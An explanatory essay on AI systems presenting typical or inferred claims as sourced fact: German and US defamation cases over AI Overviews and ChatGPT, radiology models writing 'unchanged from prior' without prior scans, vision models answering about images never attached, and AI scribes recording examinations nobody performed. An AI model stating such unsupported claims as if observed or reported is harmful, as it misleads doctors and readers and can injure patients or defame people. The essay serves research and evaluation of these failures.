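In January 2026 Google's search engine displayed an AI Overview, a summary above the search results, that said a Munich publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher to other firms that supposedly lured customers into subscriptions. Two related publishing companies sued. The regional court, LG München I, found in its *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) that none of the linked pages connected the plaintiffs with those firms. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the plaintiffs.

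The court granted most of the injunction they asked for. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the text went beyond the pages it cited. Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that no one escapes liability for a statement just because readers can check it. Readers could understand the overview without further reading, and it contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

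Jacqueline So reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) that Google planned to appeal. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the Munich view and cites a Hamburg decision that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. Four days after the Munich ruling, however, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and competition case. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand such overviews as summaries of other people's websites and declined to treat the text as the search company's own commercial communication.

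General disclaimers did help OpenAI in Georgia. ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law required him to show that the statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts" about him. The court decided that a reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read OpenAI's repeated warnings, and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

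The ruling does not show that a warning would be enough on its own, because the court also found no negligence and no damages, and Walters had admitted that he suffered none. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance, but he notes that if such disclaimers defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google over an AI Overview whose wording was more misleading. Its complaint, Wolf River Electric's *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), quotes the overview's claim that "according to recent news reports" the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says that none of the linked sites reported such a lawsuit. If that is right, the overview falsely marked its claim as reported. Google said it had acted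 quickly to fix the error, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* found that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported.

Data protection law gives people in Europe another route because it requires personal data to be accurate. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025) and its case page, ChatGPT had said he murdered two of his children. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* points out that Bernklau at least had some connection with the crimes. The false story about Holmen stopped appearing once ChatGPT could search the web, so retrieval seems to have fixed his problem, though it may have caused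 Bernklau's.

noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. One of its lawyers, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, called a "tiny disclaimer" clearly insufficient. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing.

### Whether a hedge would change the law's answer

A general disclaimer applies to every sentence an assistant writes, so readers cannot use it to tell which claims come from a source. Marking a particular claim as an inference can change how the law treats it, at least in Germany. LG München I restated the rule that a conclusion is generally an opinion, not an assertion of fact, if the average reader can recognise it as a supposition. A court judges a factual claim that damages someone's reputation mainly by whether it is true, but for an opinion it weighs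 the speaker's freedom of expression against the harm to the person described.

One version of Google's overview said only that there were "indications" of scams, and the court treated the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion. The court still banned the accusation because it rested on a connection with other firms that the court had to treat as untrue. The court also gave an opinion produced by an algorithm less weight than a person's, since such an opinion does not express anyone's conviction.

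The US Supreme Court set a similar limit in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), holding that "in my opinion" does not protect a statement that implies false facts. Even if a speaker gives the grounds for an opinion, it may imply something false if those grounds are incorrect or incomplete. An assistant could truthfully write that Bernklau's name appears in many reports of abuse trials. If it added "so he may have been a defendant", it would be marking an inference but omitting that he wrote the reports.

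## X-ray reports that cite earlier scans nobody supplied

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray usually compares it with the patient's earlier ones and records the comparison with phrases like "heart size is stable" or "unchanged from prior". In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched for 18 keywords, including "unchanged", "stable" and "prior", in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 chest X-ray reports that researchers use to train report-writing models. They found at least one keyword in 76.3% of the reports. That figure somewhat overstates how many reports make comparisons, because the most common keyword, "change", also appears in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine", which don't compare scans.

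Models trained on these reports write the same phrases. During training, a model typically receives an X-ray and the radiologist's report on it, but not the earlier scan the radiologist also looked at. It learns that reports on similar X-rays often call the heart unchanged, but it cannot learn what an unchanged heart looks like. When it then receives a single X-ray, it uses the phrase about as often as the radiologists did. Ramesh and colleagues reproduce one model's report that describes the outlines of the heart and the centre of the chest as "stable".

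"Unchanged" was a sourced claim when the radiologist wrote it, because she had both scans, but it is a typical claim when the model writes it, even if it is often true. If the heart had grown since the last scan, the model could not have detected it. The image may contain signs that earlier scans exist, such as wires from an old heart operation, but they don't show whether the heart has changed since. "Unchanged from prior" is also more misleading than "He smokes", because it implies that somebody compared two images. It is a false evidential mark, like a clinical note that records an examination nobody performed. A doctor who reads that a shadow on the lung is unchanged may decide that it needs no further tests.

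### Deleting comparisons from the training reports

Researchers can remove references to earlier scans from the training reports and retrain the model to test whether those references cause the error, whereas nobody could establish why Copilot accused Bernklau.

Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two cleaning methods. In the first, a small model flagged sentences that referred to earlier scans, and the language model GPT-3 rewrote them. The second, called GILBERT, labelled each word "keep" or "remove" and deleted the words labelled "remove". GILBERT was cheaper and came closer to the hand-edited versions, scoring 0.84 against the first method's 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It cut the number of keywords in the whole collection by 68.3%, from 259,376 to 82,074.

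Deletion works for "no interval change from prior CT", but not for "heart size is stable", which also contains information about the heart's current state. The medical annotators who prepared the test reports had to replace such sentences with a description of that state. GILBERT could only cut words, so it sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." In one example it also deleted the hedged suggestion that an abnormality "may correspond to post-radiation changes".

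The team then retrained a system that writes a report for a new X-ray by selecting the best-matching text from existing reports. Its scores rose slightly, for instance from 0.2292 to 0.2351 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the radiologist's report. Some of that gain may come from the test itself, because the annotators had also removed comparisons from the test reports.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model, RadTex, that referred to earlier scans in 43.0% of its reports. When Quigley and colleagues removed every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model, these references fell by 99.8%. The model's clinical accuracy score, which compares the conditions named in the generated and real reports, fell by 4.0%. The deleted sentences had probably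 described some of those conditions too, and Quigley and colleagues suggest that rewriting sentences instead of deleting them might reduce the loss.

The 99.8% overstates the success, because the researchers used the same search to clean the training reports and to check the results. The search did not include "stable", and a sample report from the final model still contains "Mediastinal contours are stable in appearance". But this strengthens the evidence that the problem came from the training reports, because the words the researchers removed from them almost disappeared from the output, while a word they left in remained.

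### Supplying the earlier scans

In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the comparisons with earlier scans and gave the models more of the information a radiologist has, including front and side views, the reason for the scan, and up to two earlier studies with their reports. Accuracy improved for nearly all the models and tests. The largest model's score rose from 38.65 to 43.63 out of 100 for the detailed findings and from 49.33 to 57.01 for the impression, the short summary at the end of a report.

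Kang and colleagues also tested whether this training reduced invented comparisons. They compared two versions of one model, one trained with the extra material and one without, and gave neither version that material during the test. They searched the output for 33 words and phrases such as "unchanged", "worsened" and "new". Training with the extra material lowered the share of findings sections containing any of these terms from 22.9% to 10.7%, and the share of impressions from 43.8% to 25.8%. Some training patients had earlier scans and others had none, so the model could learn to make comparisons only when a patient had them. The two versions had similar accuracy scores in this test.

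A quarter of the impressions still contained such wording. Some of it may be harmless, since "new" or "developing" need not refer to an earlier image. The model also received at most two earlier studies, so its training reports still included comparisons with scans it never received. The count covers only reports written without earlier scans, so it doesn't measure how often a model that has them misjudges what changed.

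### Questions about images that were never attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the image altogether. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to leading models without an image or any mention that it was missing. GPT-5 classified the answers, counting one as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

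Every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, teaching notes on the study, lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When Asadi and colleagues added a standard test instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates reached 90–100%. The same companies' chat apps detected missing images more often, but largely lost that advantage when told in the prompt that there was one attachment.

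Some of the answers resemble entries in a medical record. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report with the usual findings and impression sections that concluded "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected". Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on the left side of a brain. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

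The researchers also told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease far more often, and those diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. These guesses may reflect what is typical of published images rather than of patients. Most moles are harmless, but people tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gives this tendency as the reason for the tilt towards disease.

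### Accuracy without the image

Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six widely used benchmarks without the images. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 65.5% of 2,000 five-option medical questions with the images and about 44% without them.

Some of the accuracy that remains without the images is luck, since random guessing would get 20% of those questions right, and half on a yes-or-no test. But the questions also contain many clues to the answers. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

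When told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model responding as if it had an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. They say they have not identified the mechanism.

Later tests found large differences between models. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Mistral-Small-4-119B still gave 86.0% of the correct answers it had given with the image. When the researchers substituted a photograph of a cat, Gemma usually replied that it could not answer "because there is no chest". But Gemma often failed to use a real X-ray. When the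 researchers substituted another patient's X-ray that called for the opposite answer, Gemma changed only 53.6% of its originally correct answers.

On Japanese medical licensing questions with the figures removed, *JMed48k* (2026) reports that GPT-5 declined 11.2% of the time and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, while the other models almost never did. The prompt affects how often models decline. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, removed the images from science questions for 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and caution that their prompt asked models to answer, not to decide whether to abstain. Problems also remain when models do receive an image, as indicated by the title of *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), whose tests included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

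### Saying that the source is missing

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to notice a missing image. Training penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. Suppose that one model makes perfect use of the image, while another ignores it and knows only how often each answer follows each question. The difference between their average penalties is

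H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If 95% of the questions of some kind have the answer "yes", the first term is only about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A model can therefore gain at most 0.29 bits per question by looking at the image. The training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never incurs a penalty for answering one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it then answers as if it had the most likely image for that question.

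Their remedy adds the missing cases to training by pairing each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The model learns to decline the last three. In tests on 15 versions of ten models, the share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. General training in refusing questions did not have this effect. The trained models also sometimes declined valid images, at rates between 3.5% and 25.0% in four training runs of the same model.

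*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate program that, without changing the model, checks whether the image fits the question and withholds the answer if it does not. Across 14 models, the best versions of this check reduced mirage rates from 57.3–75.0% to about 6–7%. The check would probably miss an invented comparison with an earlier scan, because the current X-ray does fit a request for a report.

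Researchers have tried two approaches with X-ray reports, deleting the comparisons or supplying the earlier scans. Deletion suits a system that will never receive earlier scans, but it also leaves out the comparison doctors want, and readers may not realise that nobody made one. Supplying the scans allows a real comparison, but some patients have no earlier scans and some scans are in another hospital's files. In those cases, the model could write that it had received no earlier scan, using the comparison line that many radiology reports already have, so the doctor would know what to look for. The training and checks that make models decline to answer have so far dealt with missing or wrong images, not with cases where the current scan is valid but the earlier one is missing.

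## Clinical notes that record examinations nobody performed

An X-ray model that writes "unchanged" implies a comparison that nobody made. AI scribes, which write notes of medical consultations, sometimes imply that a doctor examined a patient she never saw. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) reports that about 30% of physician practices now use AI scribes.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes how these products work. A phone or microphone records the consultation, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A language model then condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template with set headings. Some products also draw on the patient's existing record. The clinician is supposed to read and correct the draft before anyone acts on it.

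### Headings that expect an answer

A template can lead the model to fill gaps. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) printed prompts they had tested at Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. One prompt has headings for vital signs and physical examination, and includes the instruction to "always document if drug allergies are present or not". That wording gives the model no way to record that nobody asked about allergies. The prompt also includes instructions to add nothing that the transcript doesn't mention and to leave out sections for which there is no information, so its instructions conflict when the transcript doesn't mention allergies.

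In finished notes, findings usually follow the heading "Physical exam", so a model can learn to add findings there, as it can learn to fill in an answer after "smoking status".

Better prompts help. Asgari and colleagues rewrote an earlier prompt to allow the status "unknown" and to restrict the examination section to signs, which a clinician observes, not symptoms, which a patient reports. Hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment fell from four in 25 notes to one in 25. But the new prompt differed in many other ways and the numbers are small, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

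### A census of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. In 57 consultations, British clinicians talked to actors, and another 45 were simulated American visits. The researchers wrote the remaining 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received audio, while Scribe A received the transcript and produced two versions of each note. One consultation was missing for A and B, which left 565 notes.

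Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full transcript and note, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. 618 findings remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Several findings often describe the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors.

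They sorted most of the findings into 17 groups with similar descriptions. Six of those groups bear on how scribes fill gaps:

| What the notes contained | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names and sexes | 93 | 34 | A, B, C |
| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into calendar dates | 44 | 17 | B, C |
| Physical examinations in remote consultations | 42 | 10 | B, C |
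| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Invented or altered details of symptoms | 28 | 12 | B, C |
| Counselling that never took place, and negative answers to questions nobody asked | 20 | 8 | B, C |

### Examinations over the telephone

In one telephone consultation, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section, which describes the patient's rash.

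The description of the rash probably came from the patient, since Fox and colleagues characterise this group as medical history rewritten as examination. But the heading falsely implies that a clinician looked at the rash. That is a typical claim, because clinicians usually look at a rash and nothing in this conversation suggests that this one did. It is also an intrinsic hallucination, because the clinician said the opposite.

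The same thing happened to a temperature that a patient had taken at home. Scribe C listed it among the vital signs, as if someone had measured it during the consultation. The reading came from the patient, but listing it there was misleading. The note also gave the temperature as 13.7°C instead of 37°C.

Telephone calls make these errors unusually easy to prove because a doctor cannot look into a patient's throat over the phone. In a clinic, the doctor may do so without speaking, so an examination missing from the recording may still have happened. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 42 findings represent about 13 distinct errors. They had no reliable list of which other consultations were remote, so they cannot say how often a scribe invents an examination when none took place.

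### What silence on a recording means

When an AI assistant adds a typical detail about a patient's life to a note, such as that he doesn't smoke, the detail may well be true even if he never mentioned tobacco. But when it adds something typically said in a consultation, such as a doctor's advice about aspirin, the claim is nearly always false if the recording doesn't contain it, because the doctor would have had to say it aloud.

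One clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. Scribe C recorded that the patient received this advice in the current consultation. The model may have misread the question, or it may have added the advice because doctors usually give it when aspirin comes up. Misreading seems more likely because the question contained all the necessary words, but either cause would produce the same sentence. Inferring the advice would have been a mistake anyway, because the rest of the transcript shows that the clinician did not explain the risks, though a doctor who asks this question may well go on to do so.

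The planned tests are mostly misreadings too. In one consultation the clinician wanted reception to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, if a slot was free. Scribe C's note recorded it as done in the clinic that day. This contradicts the source material, so the claim is neither inferred nor typical. Still, if finished notes mention ECGs mainly when there is a result to record, that common pattern could have obscured the rarer detail that this one had yet to be done, as in the experiments on knowledge overshadowing. Whatever the cause, the next doctor may assume the test has already been done.

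Invented details about symptoms are a closer parallel to "He smokes". In one note, Scribe B reported that the patient's symptoms affected their sleep, which nobody had mentioned. This could be true, but the recording can't show whether it is. Whether the claim is typical depends on the complaint, since a bad cough keeps most people awake and a mild rash doesn't. Negative answers to questions nobody asked are often typical claims too. Most patients have not coughed up blood, for example, so a note that a patient denies it will usually be correct that they haven't, but it falsely implies that someone asked.

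### Names, sexes and dates

When a patient's name was inaudible, some notes used an invented one throughout. Unlike a guess about whether a patient smokes, an invented name is plausible but unlikely to be right, because even the most common names belong to a small share of patients. Scribe C called one patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Guessing a typical name would not produce this, but speech recognition software might if it matched an unclear sound to a medical term.

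A patient's sex is easier to guess. Several of Scribe A's notes treated the patient as female from the first line, although nobody had stated a sex. Scribe A had only the transcript, so it could not have judged by voice. The claim was inferred if it came from a detail such as a menstrual symptom, and typical if it came from which sex usually has the complaint. Scribe C's note described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". Neither explanation fits that error, because it went against both the evidence and the base rate.

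The dates are mostly inferred. One patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C's note gave the date as 9 August 2026 because the product had counted back from the day the researchers replayed the consultation. In a real clinic this would normally give the right date, and few readers would need to know that the software had worked it out. The reviewing models rated only two of the 44 findings as highly important. In another consultation "last December" was recorded as December 2025, which conflicted with the age the patient had given in the same conversation.

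None of the products had access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would supply the name and sex. The share of notes with at least one error falls from 31.3% to 27.3% if invented identities are not counted, and to 24.8% if dates are also left out. Fox and colleagues warn against reading 24.8% as the rate for products connected to a record. A record might not prevent every error of these two kinds, and it might prevent errors of other kinds.

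Scribes also invent unusual details. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. The typical entry would have been "no known allergies", since most people can take aspirin. The invented allergy could lead a doctor to withhold the drug from someone who may be having a heart attack.

### How firm the count is

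Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which findings the models had upheld. One, an author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 she saw. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be genuine. In one of those, a clinician had explained that a rash which doesn't fade under pressure can be a sign of meningitis, and the note recorded such a rash as if someone had observed it.

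The models may therefore have rejected many real errors, and the share of notes with an error depends heavily on how strict the models are told to be. Alternatively, the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were asked to check, since they agreed with 45 of 46 items. Fox and colleagues had no doctor-written notes for comparison, and they did not test how many of the errors a doctor would catch before signing. They build evaluation tools commercially but used none of those tools in the study.

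### Invented details in a working hospital

Evidence from real patients is less precise but points more directly to assistants stating what is typical as if it had been reported. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports a 16-week trial in the outpatient clinics of an Australian hospital service, in which 100 clinicians used a scribe in 7,499 consultations. Of the 43 who answered a survey, about 20 (47%) said the scribe had produced hallucinations, and about four of those said it did so frequently.

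The invented details included smoking status, living arrangements, drug allergies, weight and blood pressure. Memon and colleagues also observed that the tool was biased "towards particular diagnoses and their typical features", always favouring more common diseases and their symptoms. One doctor wrote that the tool had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

We would expect this from a model that fills gaps with whatever usually accompanies a disease. But the survey relied on what clinicians noticed and remembered, and nobody compared their examples with recordings, so a smoking status that surprised a doctor may have come from a remark she had forgotten. Memon and colleagues suspect that poorly written instructions caused some hallucinations, because clinicians could customise their own templates and many found this difficult.

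Most respondents still liked the tool, and 88% thought it produced good notes. A senior clinician on the project team compared 18 of its notes with the doctors' own notes of the same consultations. He scored the tool's notes higher overall, mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83 for the doctors' notes).

### Rates per sentence, per note and per doctor

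The figure from Asgari and colleagues sounds far more reassuring. Pairs of doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes written by GPT-4 and found 191 (1.47%) that the transcripts did not support. Many of the transcripts came from the same set of British mock consultations that Fox and colleagues used.

Much of the gap between 1.47% and 31.3% comes from the unit. The 450 notes had about 29 sentences each. If every sentence had the same independent 1.47% chance of being unsupported, the share of notes with at least one such sentence would be

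1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 35%

The real share was probably lower, because the errors were unevenly spread. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups with 25 notes each, and one, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations. Without that set-up, the same calculation gives about 28%.

These results are close to the census figure partly by chance. Fox and colleagues also counted omissions, which Asgari and colleagues counted separately, and they tested products from 2026, whereas the earlier study used a 2023 version of GPT-4. But the calculation shows that the two headline figures need not conflict. The rate per note is more useful to a doctor who opens a single note, because she doesn't know which of the 29 sentences to doubt.

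The 47% from the Australian trial is a share of clinicians, which is a third unit. Participants used the scribe in 75 consultations on average. If each had a 1% chance of noticing an invention in any given note, about 53% would have noticed at least one in 75 notes (1 − 0.99^75). This is a rough guide because some used the tool far more than others, but 47% of clinicians could easily correspond to a noticed invention in fewer than 1% of notes.

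### What regulators require

In July 2026, the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, decided in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* that most scribes are not medical devices. A product falls outside the rules if its maker intends it only to summarise a consultation for a clinician to review, without adding "information beyond what was discussed during the encounter". NHS England had advised that software using generative AI to summarise consultations would probably count as a device.

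An invented examination goes beyond what anyone discussed, but the MHRA classifies products by their intended purpose, and unintended output doesn't in itself change that purpose. The MHRA describes hallucination as a well-known hazard and tells manufacturers to reduce such risks through design before relying on warnings.

Other regulators have set a different threshold or have not yet set one. Fox and colleagues explain that Australia treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state, which might cover a tool that records unsupported conclusions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration had published only a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with comments due by October 2026. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing their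 notes, but there is no agreed way to calculate that rate, so a supplier could choose to calculate it per sentence.

The British decision relies on the clinician who reviews the draft. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that doctors are not trained to judge the accuracy of these products. The RCP, the professional body for British physicians, worries that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts.

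The Munich court refused to let Google rely on readers to check its AI-written summaries. A doctor can check a draft note more easily than those readers can check a summary, because she was at the consultation. She will probably notice an examination she never did, but a plausible detail about the patient's sleep or home life is harder to rule out from memory. One doctor in the Australian trial said of a long passage in a draft, "I don't know whether it actually happened or not happened". The doctor could not recall the whole consultation, so was "just trusting what it wrote down", and pointed out that checking everything could take as long as writing the note.

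## The dispute over whether a reasonable inference is an error

Anyone who counts the errors in an AI-written text has to decide whether to include claims that nobody stated but that follow reasonably from what people did say. Counting them can make the error rate several times higher. Researchers raised the problem in 2024 for summaries of everyday chats, and by 2026 they were arguing about it for clinical notes.

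### Johnny's parents

In one chat that GPT-4 summarised, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. She can't, because she is working long hours too, and she reminds him that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", but neither says whose child he is in the chat.

Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, a plausible claim supported by circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation. It is also an inferred claim, because two people are more likely to split the kindergarten run by weekday if the child is theirs.

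Researchers asked GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, to summarise short chats invented by linguists and real spoken conversations. Two professional fact-checkers marked every passage that distorted the conversation or lacked evidence in it, and one of the researchers, a linguist, sorted these passages by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such passage. An earlier study had found errors in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries.

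Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the two models' errors, but only 1% of those made by BART, an older and smaller model trained to summarise. More than half of BART's errors were logical, such as a misplaced "not". These figures are shares of errors, so part of the increase comes from the newer models making fewer errors of other kinds.

The count also depends on what the fact-checkers treated as an error. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and "a logical inference", yet "their son" still counted as one. The two fact-checkers often disagreed. Their agreement was 67% on F1, a score that reaches 100% only if both mark exactly the same passages.

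Ferracane and colleagues are not sure that "their son" should count as an error. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. Parents don't need to tell each other whose son Johnny is, so they would leave it out of the chat even if GPT-4 was right. They conclude that such inferences may be reasonable in everyday conversation, though a doctor has more reason to worry if a summary includes diabetes that was only inferred.

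Grice's principle explains why the words "our son" are missing, but it is not evidence that Johnny is their son. If he were Greg's nephew, they would both know that too, and neither would mention it. The kindergarten rota is what supports the inference that he is their son. In another example, Peyton asks Cameron for a video game, Cameron's reply begins with "Honey", and the summary calls Peyton "their daughter". Greg also calls Betsy "honey", so the same word suggests a partner in one chat and a child in the other. A reader can tell which is meant only by knowing who usually asks for video games and who usually collects children.

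### Detectors and newer models

Ferracane and colleagues tested whether four established automatic detectors could tell which of these summaries contained an error. The detectors scored between 40% and 50% for accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers' best method gave ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error, including one that defined circumstantial inference, and reached 70%. When it had to find the exact passages containing errors, its F1 score was only 33%.

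Unsupported passages are still hard to detect. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six human-labelled datasets covering tasks from summarization to translation. The best method tested located unsupported passages with an F1 of 52%. Huang and Lane attribute this to subtle errors and to unclear boundaries and unreliable labels in the human annotations, so a detector may be marked wrong for disagreeing with a doubtful label.

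Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to make the labels clearer by adding a middle category for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. For example, one summary says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters, but the article says only that he wore a green jacket, which is what the winner receives. They classified 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and other models, and about 9% fell into this category. Models used as detectors mostly classified them as faithful. Another 15% of the sentences were unfaithful, though only 6% of GPT-5's were.

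Under these definitions, "their son" would count as fabricated, though another group treats it as a possibly reasonable inference. It would not fit the middle category because no reference work could show that the Johnny in this chat is Greg and Betsy's child, whereas anyone can look up what a green jacket means in golf.

Some researchers have kept to a literal standard. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints a prompt for a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge must accept only what the source directly supports or "trivially" entails, and reject a sentence when in doubt. Abridge, the scribe company where Ferracane and Lipton worked, has moved towards finer grades, with one scale that divides circumstantial support into reasonable and questionable inference and another that rates how serious an unsupported claim is.

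### A literal judge and a permissive one

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that a literal standard is wrong for medicine. They belong to Augnito's research group, and the company sells clinical documentation software. They had a language model write notes from 100 anonymised conversations between doctors and patients. The notes followed the common SOAP format, which has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the diagnosis (assessment) and the plan.

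The average hallucination rate was 35.2% when measured by a literal model judge, which flagged any claim that nobody had explicitly made. It was 9.1% for the same notes when measured by a permissive judge, which could accept reasonable clinical inferences. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

Vachhani and colleagues describe a patient who has burning pain after meals and at night and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor may never say "peptic ulcer disease", but a note without a working diagnosis would be incomplete. If developers trained models to satisfy a literal judge, the models might learn to leave such reasoning out. The researchers sort claims into five tiers, the second of which has two parts:

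| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Drug names | Glucophage | Metformin, the same drug | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
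| 5. Contradiction | Denies alcohol | Alcohol-related | Hallucinated |

The permissive judge checks each claim separately against the facts from the whole conversation, allowing for synonyms and paraphrases. If it finds no match, it still accepts the claim if it is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a more technical phrasing. It may call a claim hallucinated only if none of these apply, and it must give a reason. It also receives entries from medical reference works, which help it match drug names and connect symptoms with diagnoses.

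The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because two judges can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same claims. Vachhani and colleagues compare the judges claim by claim for only one conversation.

Much of the drop from 35.2% may also come from recognising paraphrases rather than from allowing inferences. In that one conversation, the permissive judge accepted ten claims that the literal judge had rejected. Five of them only put the patient's words into medical language, such as "emesis" for vomiting. Those five claims were sourced, so accepting them would lower the rate even if every inference still counted as an error.

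### How typical claims get through

The example of overreach in the five tiers is really a contradiction, because the patient said he had no family history. Vachhani and colleagues define overreach as information with "no inferential basis whatsoever", but a claim about what is typical does have some basis, the base rate, and it doesn't clearly fit any of the tiers.

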